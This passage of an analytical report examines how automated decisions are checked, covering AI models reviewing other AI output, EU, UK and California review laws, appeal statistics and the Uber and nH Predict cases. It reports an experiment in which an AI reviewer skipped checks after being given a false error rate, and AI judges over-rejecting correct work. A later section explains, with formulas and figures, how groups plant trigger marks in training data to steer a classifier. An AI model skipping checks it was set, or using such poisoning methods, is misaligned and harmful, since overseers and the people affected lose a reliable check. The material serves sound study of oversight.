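An intervention rate close to zero is just as hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be approving everything or the system may hardly ever make a mistake. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of interventions can't measure.

An organisation needs to know both c and f. A random audit can estimate both, provided that the auditor doesn't see what the system or the reviewer decided. In the example, auditing 100 overrides would be enough to show that only about one in five was right. Finding the errors that the reviewer approved takes more work, because they make up less than 1% of the approved decisions. It takes less work to plant known errors among the ordinary cases and count how many the reviewer catches. With 100 planted errors,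 an estimate of 60% would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, as Lijo notes. They also make errors more common, and the experiment with cluttered bags suggests that this makes people more attentive. A test in which half the cases are wrong will therefore overstate the performance of a reviewer who normally sees one error in 50 cases. Spreading the planted errors thinly over several months is better.

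### Using AI to review AI

An organisation might use a second AI system as the reviewer, because software does not get bored and can check every case. Lijo tested this in an experiment whose reviewers were all AI models, so the results do not directly show how people behave.

In the experiment, one model drafted briefs with nine figures on three companies' quarterly results, and Lijo inserted a wrong figure into some of them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed each draft and could look up one line of the companies' accounts at a time. Its instructions were to count each lookup as a loss of three minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours. In one part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer this rate, it checked at least part of every draft and let no errors through. When he told it instead that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing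 in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure.

The model's arithmetic was sound. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes. At a 3% error rate, skipping the check would lose an average of only 18 minutes (3% of ten hours), so skipping it would save time on average. At the true rate of 30%, skipping it would lose 180 minutes. The reviewer failed because somebody had given it a false error rate. Lijo also told it to treat such claims as unverified, but this hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and still checked nothing. An organisation that is overconfident about its system could easily pass that confidence on to an AI reviewer through its instructions.

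AI reviewers can also reject too many correct answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review an assistant's restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all of a customer's criteria or broke exactly one. The models could always see the customer reviews that exposed the problem. Chen and colleagues varied how much the assistant wrote about the checks it claimed to have made. Across 4,551 judgements, the models caught 99% to 100% of the wrong recommendations, but they also rejected 39% of the correct ones when the assistant gave no account of its checks and 60% when it gave a detailed one.

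The worst model, an open-weight one from Alibaba, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, and it was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The rates for two Claude models rose less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Much of the problem came from customer reviews that didn't show which restaurant they described. Labelling each review with its restaurant cut the worst model's false rejections from 96% to 65%.

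A third weakness is that models tend to favour their own outputs. Chen and colleagues list this self-preference among the known biases of AI judges, and it may arise because a model's own outputs are more familiar to it. This matters if an agency uses the same model to draft decisions and to judge an official's corrections to them. The two copies may also share blind spots, in which case the review is not an independent check.

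These results count against letting an AI reviewer make the final decision, but AI may still help choose which cases a person should review. Google's Gemma 3, one of the smaller models in Chen and colleagues' experiment, wrongly rejected only about 5% of correct recommendations when the reviews had labels and the assistant gave no account of its checks. It caught at least 94% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would flag about 190 of the 200 errors in the 10,000 decisions above, along with 490 correct decisions. About 28% of the 680 flagged decisions would be wrong, far above the 7.7% at which the human reviewer starts to help. The reviewer would correct about 114 errors and wrongly overturn about 25 correct decisions, reducing the total number of wrong decisions from 200 to about 111.

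This calculation assumes that the errors are as easy to spot as a bad restaurant review, and that the reviewer is no worse at judging cases the AI has already flagged. Neither assumption is certain, but the calculation still shows that the same reviewer can do harm or good depending on which cases they receive.

AI might also make the human reviewer better informed. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that it could translate technical material for courts and legislators, point out the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions and let outsiders query large records cheaply. This is a proposal for American administrative law, and he offers no trials to show that it works. But if cost stops people from checking decisions, lowering it should let them check more.

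### Legal tests of real human review

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green looked at 41 policies calling for a person to oversee an algorithm. His main objection, as Crick summarises it in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), is that the policies often expect people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. The policies may also reassure the public about systems that governments should not be using. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should produce evidence that its planned oversight works and obtain public approval. More recent rules require more than a person's presence, but less than Green proposes.

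Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the law classifies as high-risk, including many that governments and employers use for decisions about benefits, jobs and policing. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover competence and authority well, but they set no minimum time per case or required catch rate. The mammogram experiment also gives little reason to think that being aware of automation bias is enough to resist it.

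The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments may waive this for policing if they consider it disproportionate. Both people may still confirm a wrong match if they have only the same two photographs to compare.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules just before their original start date of 2 August, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. The rules were delayed partly because the technical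 standards for complying with them weren't ready.

California has a narrower law on discipline and dismissal at work. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, they must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and they may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker must receive written notice that software was the main basis for the decision and that a person reviewed it. If someone bringing a case shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

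The corroboration rule is weak because it lets the reviewer rely on the same data that produced the output, instead of witness interviews, personnel files or examples of the employee's work. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for slowness because her faulty scanner recorded items late. A reviewer who compares the recommendation with the scanner's log will find that they match, while one who talks to her supervisor may learn about the scanner. Only the second review could save her job, but both appear to satisfy the rule.

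The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed this problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. The warehouse reviewer who looked only at the log would not meet that standard. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. The committee's proposals are recommendations to the government and are not yet binding.

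## Checking whether the people affected can challenge a decision

A reviewer inside an organisation sees only the file. The person affected by a decision often knows things the file leaves out, such as where she was on a certain day or how many hours she worked. She can bring this knowledge to the people responsible by challenging the decision, but if any of several steps in that process fails, the decision stands.

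### The steps of a challenge

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an ideal challenge as an argument. Someone learns of a harmful decision, gets an explanation, considers whether to object and makes a case. The operator may defend the decision, and somebody then settles the dispute. In practice, operators are often less cooperative. Diakopoulos cites Pi and colleagues, who found that operators may deny responsibility, withhold information, close complaint channels or delay.

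To challenge a decision, people have to know that it was made and that software played a part in it. A driver whose app stops working notices at once, but a job applicant who hears nothing may never find out that a program rejected her. Even people who know about a decision may not know their rights. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them. MedCity News (2025) reports that KFF, a health policy organisation, found that only 40% of US consumers believe the law lets them take an insurer's refusal to a government agency or an outside medical expert.

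The people affected then need reasons for the decision, and Diakopoulos distinguishes two kinds. If a bank's software refuses a loan, the explanation might be that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The justification might be that lending to people with such high debts would break the bank's policy on responsible lending. She can challenge the explanation by showing that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts, and the justification by arguing that a fair-lending rule should override the policy. A letter telling her only that she did not meet the bank's criteria gives her neither the explanation nor the justification. An explanation is usually enough to expose a competence failure, but people also need the justification to challenge a goal failure.

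With or without good reasons, a person affected by a decision has to judge whether objecting is worth the trouble. If a refusal cost her $200 and she thinks she has an even chance of winning, an appeal is worth $100 to her on average, which may not cover the wages she loses by taking a day off work. She may also worry about annoying an employer or agency she still depends on.

Challenging a decision takes time and evidence, and the operator often holds the evidence. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator should have to show that its decision was fair, instead of the individual having to prove that it wasn't. Michigan's unemployment agency in effect accepted this burden of proof when it began reversing fraud findings it could not support with weekly wage records.

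Appeals also have to go to someone independent who has the power to change the decision. An official who reruns the same program on the same data will get the same result.

Finally, a successful appeal has to lead to a remedy. A patient who wins after six months may get her money back, but she can't get back the weeks of therapy she missed while recovering from a stroke. Her win may also not help other patients with the same complaint. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, warn that a systemic harm may persist unless somebody brings individual grievances together.

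### How many errors appeals correct

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 5,000 of them are wrong. Its own reviewers fix 2,000 and spoil none, which leaves 3,000 people with a wrong decision. If 2% of those people appeal and 80% of their appeals succeed, the number of corrections is

3,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 48

The other 2,952 wrong decisions stand.

| Appeal rate among the 3,000 | Share of those appeals that succeed | Corrected | Still wrong |
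|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 48 | 2,952 |
| 2% | 100% | 60 | 2,940 |
| 20% | 80% | 480 | 2,520 |
| 20% | 100% | 600 | 2,400 |

A perfect appeal process would correct only 12 more decisions, because it would help only people who already appeal. Getting ten times as many people to appeal would correct 432 more.

The appeal rate can be as low as 2% even when no single step stops nearly everyone. Suppose half of the 3,000 people learn that software was involved, 40% of those get usable reasons, 25% of those decide to object, and 40% of those manage to file an appeal in time. Multiplying the four shares gives 2%. If the other shares stayed the same, telling everyone about the software would double the appeal rate to 4%, but 96% of the wrong decisions would still go unchallenged.

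The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how well the appeal system works or how often the agency is wrong. Suppose another 20 people appeal against correct decisions and lose. The agency then reverses 48 of 80 appeals, or 60%, even though 97% of its decisions were right before anyone appealed and appeals fixed only 1.6% of the wrong ones. To find out how many wrong decisions nobody appealed, the agency would need to audit a random sample of its decisions.

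Appeals can achieve far more if the agency treats them as warnings. If one of the 48 successful appeals exposes a faulty rule that also affected 1,000 other people, and the agency reopens all their cases, that one appeal leads to 1,001 corrections. Moreira and colleagues count this use of appeals among the purposes of contestation, because patterns in the complaints can reveal a system's blind spots. It works only if the agency looks for those patterns and then contacts people who never complained.

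### Appeals against American health insurers

American health insurance has some of the best figures on appeals, although they do not separate denials that involved AI from the rest. Medicare Advantage is a government-funded programme in which private insurers cover mainly older people. Doctors often need an insurer's approval, known as prior authorization, before treating these patients. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers partially or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

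That works out at roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so appeals changed about 9% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong, so the share of all denials that needed changing could be anywhere from about 9%, if none of them were, to about 98%, if all of them were. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, so the true share is likely to be well below 98%. But even if unappealed denials were wrong only half as often as appealed ones, nearly 1.5 million wrong denials stood. A reversal does not always mean the insurer made a mistake, since a doctor may have sent better records with the appeal.

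Appeals are much rarer in the plans that people buy for themselves on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. According to KFF figures quoted by Likelier, a website that compiles statistics, consumers appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied in-network claims in 2024, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they appealed. Appeals therefore reversed about one denial in 1,000. Many of the denials that stood may not have harmed a patient. KFF found that insurers cited lack of medical necessity for only 6% of denials in 2023, and some of the rest would have been billing matters between the insurer and a clinic.

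Few marketplace customers take their appeal to an independent reviewer. KFF initially reported 5,000 external appeals for 2023, or 3% of the cases in which an insurer had upheld its own decision. People who have lost once may reasonably expect to lose again, and those who most need treatment may be too ill to continue.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns the care that Medicare Advantage patients receive after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has a program, nH Predict, that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with others in a database. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the families of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment. They also allege that the company disciplined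 staff who departed from the program's predictions, and that it refused to show patients the program's reports, saying they were proprietary.

The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs infer this from their belief that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Even if they are right about the reversals, that figure covers only the denials that people appealed. In the hypothetical agency, wrongly treated people won 80% of their appeals although only 3% of decisions were wrong. Michigan's 93% was much stronger evidence because officials had also reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed.

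The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but they cite a KFF study of marketplace plans. The 11.5% appeal rate for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage is a closer comparison, but still an imperfect one, because many of the disputed decisions ended care that had already begun.

UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed on 4 September 2026, it accepts that patients can appeal to independent review organisations, which can reinstate their benefits, and that the appeals process has five stages. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and that staff do not use it to decide coverage (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

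No court has yet decided who is right. A judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company designed it to do and how staff used it, but not its source code, data or rules. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong, or that the program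 caused them.

The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). That would be four years after the suit began. Three of the patients who were suing in their own names in April 2024 had died by September 2026, and their estates have taken over their claims. Patients like these need a remedy within days, which the independent review organisations are more likely to provide than a class action. But the lawsuit can examine the practice behind the denials, which the individual appeals can't.

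### Rights to information, reasons and challenge

European law gives people several rights at different steps of a challenge.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What people can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest |
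| Article 22C, UK GDPR | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest |
| Article 86, EU AI Act | Decisions with significant adverse effects that an organisation bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems | A clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
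| Articles 17, 20 and 21, EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms' decisions to remove or restrict content and accounts | Reasons, a free internal complaint, and access to an outside dispute body |

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where organisations rely on a contract or consent, they must offer at least the three safeguards in the table. Other articles require organisations to tell people that they use automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about a credit check in Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would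 not be enough.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. People therefore depend more on the appeal process, since fewer of them can object that a computer should not have made the decision. The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025, which PPC Land reports would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

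Neither version covers a decision in which a person had a real part, so an organisation may argue that a brief human check takes its decisions outside the rules. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how a regulator or court judges the check. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by covering decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. But it gives the person affected a right only to an explanation, not to a new decision. It also applies only to systems on the Act's high-risk list, and most of the duties for those systems do not start until December 2027.

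None of these three articles gives people an independent hearing. The human intervention in Article 22 and Article 22C comes from the organisation that made the decision. People can still complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but both usually take much longer.

The Digital Services Act goes further for people whose posts or accounts a platform has restricted. The platform must explain and justify the restriction by stating the facts it relied on, the law or term of service it applied, and whether it used automation. Users then have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually at little or no cost. The body's decisions aren't binding, so a platform that loses there may still keep the post down. Very small platforms are exempt from most of these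 duties.

Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. As with the insurers, a high reversal rate could come from careless moderation, from a fair complaints process or from users who complain only when they are sure to win. The reports can't show how many wrongful removals nobody complained about.

### Uber's automated deactivations

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021, according to the CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026). The complaint covered what Uber told drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The Dutch data protection authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters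 in the Netherlands.

The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The authority found that the software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. It found no human involvement in any of these decisions. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed.

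The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced four days later. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber broke the ban on fully automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and did not tell drivers enough about the automated decision-making. The lack of information made the lack of human review worse, because a driver who doesn't know that software closed his account is unlikely to demand that a person review the decision.

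Uber disputes the decision and has appealed. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. The second claim contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings, so the courts may have to settle it. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes other years and drivers suspended over suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company says it discontinued the policies years ago and that drivers can now get a human review and appeal. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

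The authority based the fine on Uber's size as well as its conduct. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber, and the authority imposed a little under half of that. Uber may never pay the full amount. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or was being challenged by companies.

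The drivers got this far largely because they acted together. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, helped them seek data about the decisions, and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme took on the legal work. A driver alone would have had little chance of showing that his suspension was part of a wider practice. Their complaint also led to two fines against Uber: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data to the United States. Uber is contesting both.

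The remedy for individual drivers is much weaker. The decision came six years after the complaint, and the fine does not repay drivers' lost earnings. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation. A driver wrongly suspended in 2018 may therefore have gone eight years without compensation, even though the complaint led to one of the largest data protection fines in Europe.

### AI-drafted appeals

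A chatbot can read a refusal letter, find the rule it relies on and draft an appeal in minutes. This should help people who have the evidence but struggle with official language, and it reduces the effort of objecting over a small sum. It can't help someone who never learned about the decision, and it can't supply records that only the operator holds. If the chatbot invents a rule and the appeal cites it, the mistake may damage a good case.

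Making appeals easier also leads to more appeals, including weak ones. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board warned that complaint volumes, driven partly by AI, were straining data protection authorities, according to PPC Land. How easier appeals affect corrections depends on how many extra appeals the organisation can hear.

In the hypothetical agency, 60 people with wrong decisions and 20 with correct ones appealed. Suppose free drafting tools raise the appeal rate to 20% among the 3,000 people with wrong decisions and to 1% among the 97,000 with correct ones. The agency then receives 600 justified appeals and 970 unjustified ones, which raises the total from 80 to 1,570, nearly 20 times as many.

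| Appeals the agency can hear in a year | Wrong decisions corrected |
|---|---|
| 80, as before | About 24 |
| 157 | 48 |
| 500 | About 153 |
| All 1,570 | 480 |

The table assumes that the agency hears appeals in random order and still upholds 80% of the justified ones. If it can hear no more appeals than before, the tools halve the number of corrections, because unjustified appeals take up a larger share of its time. It has to hear about twice as many before the tools increase the number of corrections. If it hears 500 appeals, it corrects more than three times as many errors, but someone who would have appealed without the tool now has only about a one in three chance of a hearing that year.

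The agency's reversal rate would fall from 60% to about 31% even if it heard every appeal and corrected ten times as many errors. A manager who judged the tools by that rate might decide that they produced mostly baseless appeals and make appealing harder, for instance by charging a fee or shortening the deadline. A fee would discourage some weak appeals, but it would also discourage people with good cases and little money.

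An agency can handle appeals better by grouping those that concern the same rule. If 300 people object to the same wage calculation, the agency can examine it once, apply the answer to all of them, and check the files of people who did not appeal. Software could help sort the appeals, while a person with the power to change the rule decides whether the complaint is right.

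## Resisting and working around a system from outside

A person whose appeal gets no result may stop appealing and instead avoid the system, give it false information, learn its rules well enough to get around them, or coordinate with others who have the same problem. These tactics don't require a reply from the system's owner, so they attract people who have never received one.

### Couriers and their apps

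Some of the most complete evidence comes from food delivery, where an app assigns the orders and often the shifts. Bonini and Treré (2024), in *Algorithms of Resistance*, studied couriers in Italy, Spain, China, India and Mexico. Stefano, a courier in Livorno, forgot to cancel a Deliveroo shift and then found that the app was giving him only quiet hours. Other couriers in a WhatsApp group explained that his reliability score had dropped from 100% to 98%, and one taught him how to cancel without losing points.

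Nobody outside the company knows the rules for certain, so couriers have to work them out. A group in Turin, organised by a lawyer, ran experiments, changing one thing at a time, such as a courier's distance from the restaurant, and watching how the app allocated orders. Many of the theories in couriers' chats are probably wrong, but couriers act on them anyway.

Some couriers refuse low-paying orders because they believe the app will raise the pay. In Mexico and China, couriers who have reached their daily target log out so that the remaining orders go to colleagues. Italian couriers swap shifts, which their apps do not allow, by announcing in a chat exactly when they will release a shift so that a colleague can be ready to take it. In 2021, DoorDash drivers in a private Facebook group of more than 26,000 members turned down low-paying orders together, under the hashtag #DeclineNow, to push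 up the base pay. The drivers had leverage because the company still needed people to deliver the food, much as a government needs officials and soldiers.

Resistance can lead a company to repair its system without being asked. Drivers for the Indonesian platform Gojek wrote unauthorised apps to fix problems with the official one, and Gojek copied some of their improvements. Other couriers have left the platforms altogether. In 2021, a group in Florence founded its own delivery cooperative, Robin Food.

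People who depend on a benefits office may be less able to resist or work around a flawed system than couriers who work through an app. They can't take their claim to a competitor, and they have far fewer decisions to learn from. A courier sees dozens of the app's decisions in a week and can compare them with the decisions hundreds of colleagues receive, while a claimant may get one decision a year.

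### Fans, influencers and artists

Fans of the Korean band BTS have played its songs continuously on several devices, using accounts that American fans created and shared abroad. According to Bonini and Treré, Spotify's software treated the surge as a rising trend and added the songs to more playlists.

In March 2016, Instagram announced that it would rank posts by predicted interest instead of date. Many creators reported smaller audiences, and some organised into "pods", groups whose members like and comment on one another's posts to lift them in the ranking. Instagram forbids such exchanges, but the members Bonini and Treré interviewed thought them fair because real people did the liking. They regarded bots and bought likes as cheating. Pods can't help everyone, because lifting one post in the ranking pushes others down.

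Visual artists have used tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023 and 2024. The tools make small changes to a picture that people hardly notice but that can mislead a model trained on it. Glaze is meant to stop the model from learning the artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to make it learn false links between words and images.

### Planting a pattern in the training data

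A single user can hardly change what a model learns from millions of records, but a group may be able to. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large the group has to be. Suppose a job platform trains a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, on its users' résumés and listed skills. Some freelancers agree to put the same unusual but harmless mark in their résumés, and all list web development as their skill. If the model learns to connect the mark with web development, it will label a résumé with the mark as a web developer's.

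For a platform that trains the best possible classifier for its data, *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the bound on the group's success as

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the pattern. S(α) is the chance that the model gives the chosen label to a randomly picked person's record after that person adds the pattern to it.

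If a group controls 1% of the data (α = 0.01) and uses a pattern found in 0.1% of the rest, then (1 − α)/α is 99. The group's success rate is therefore at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or 90.1%.

This number comes from counting records. Out of 100,000 résumés, 1,000 belong to the group, and 99 of the other 99,000 happen to carry the mark. The best classifier gives each exact résumé the label that is most common among its copies in the data. It can choose another label for a member's résumé only if at least as many outsiders as members have that exact résumé, with a different label. The 99 outsiders can therefore change the label on at most 99 of the members' résumés, so at least 901 of the 1,000 get the label the group wanted.

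| Group's share of the data | Pattern's share of ordinary data | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90.1% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 80.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.0% |

A rare pattern can therefore make up for a small group. The low figures in the last two rows are worst-case guarantees, and the group may do much better, partly because outsiders who carry the mark may already have the label the group wants. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) uses a separate quantity, Δ, to measure how poorly the chosen label fits the pattern in ordinary data. Hardt and colleagues multiply ξ by Δ, which is at most 1, so the simpler formula above is the cautious one. Their full version also allows for a classifier that is not optimal, and they corrected that part in 2024.

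Researchers used almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers to test whether a group could control a model's output by marking its training data. The mark was a rarely used small dash after every 20th word. When the group could change both the text and the listed skill, it controlled the output reliably with less than 0.5% of the training data, fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired label, or between 1% and 5% of all the data, depending on the job. Even then, the model added the label to its list of skills but did not consistently rank it first. Changing only the text is more realistic for job applicants, who can edit their résumés but not the employer's record of whom it hired.

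Longer training improved the model's performance and also made it easier for the group to steer, because a well-trained model picks up faint patterns that a poorly trained one misses.

Getting people to join is a separate problem. Suppose full success is worth $100 to each member, joining costs $20, and people who stay out get half the benefit. Joining then pays only if the group's success rate is above 40%. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the rate would have to exceed 200%, so nobody would join out of self-interest. Hardt and colleagues use this reasoning, from the economist Mancur Olson, to explain why groups may need outside money or organisers to get started. The couriers' chats may help by building friendships and making freeloaders visible.

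### Rival groups and defences

More than one group may try this on the same model. If a second group of 1,000 freelancers uses the same mark and wants the same label, the two act as one group with 2% of the data, and their guarantee rises to 95.1%. If the second group wants a different label, the groups cancel each other out and neither has any guarantee. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for any number of groups, which a group can calculate while knowing little about the others. It builds on *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), which showed how a single group could estimate its chances from its members' pooled data.

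Groups can also undermine each other by accident. In experiments reported in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), success rates fell from almost 100% for a group acting alone to nearly 25% when another was active. In one test, the groups had chosen different characters and different target jobs, but the software that prepared the text for the model treated both characters as the same, which neither group could have seen from outside. Members' mistakes can also weaken a group. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that mistakes in the labels did more harm than other mistakes, so an organiser may do better with a small, disciplined group than with a large, careless one.

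One defence available to platforms is differentially private training, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise. It is meant to protect privacy, but Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowding Out the Noise* that it also raises the number of people a group needs to influence the model. Using it to shut out organised users would also make a company's model less accurate. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that any company has adopted it for that purpose.

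Another defence is to detect the manipulation. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first check whether the overall spread of ratings looks distorted, then look for accounts that appear repeatedly where it does. When they reassigned the same manipulated ratings to fewer accounts, their score for telling manipulators from other users rose from 0.5, which is chance, to about 0.8. A fraudster with a handful of fake accounts should therefore be easier to identify than thousands of real people who each act once. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) tests a defence that infers manipulators' methods and follows them as they adapt. The defence needed a filtering step to stop it drifting towards features that honest content shares.

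Users depend on retraining too, because all these methods fail if the platform never trains on the group's data. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) tests a way to correct a model from outside without retraining it. In its experiments, simulated users of an image classifier pooled what they had learned from its answers and made small changes to their pictures before submitting them. This closed most of the accuracy gap for the categories the classifier handled worst. Pooling could take less effort than acting alone, even in groups of five to ten. The method suits a competence failure, but it would not help people who object to the classifier's purpose.

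### Whether strong systems keep weak spots

Even a system that far outperforms people can have flaws they can exploit. Go programs had been much stronger than any human player for years when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) described an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the best of them. The opponent played Go badly by ordinary standards, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Its best-known method was to induce KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect. People could learn this method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

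The fault was difficult to repair. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training on positions featuring the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, but they still have weak spots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter test, in which a model passed a set only if it answered all four variants correctly four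 times each.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions. Because these mistakes recur, people resisting the system can learn them and tell others about them, which would be no use if the mistakes were random.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their results can't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The results also don't show that people are more reliable, since individual testers got 91% of the original questions right. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

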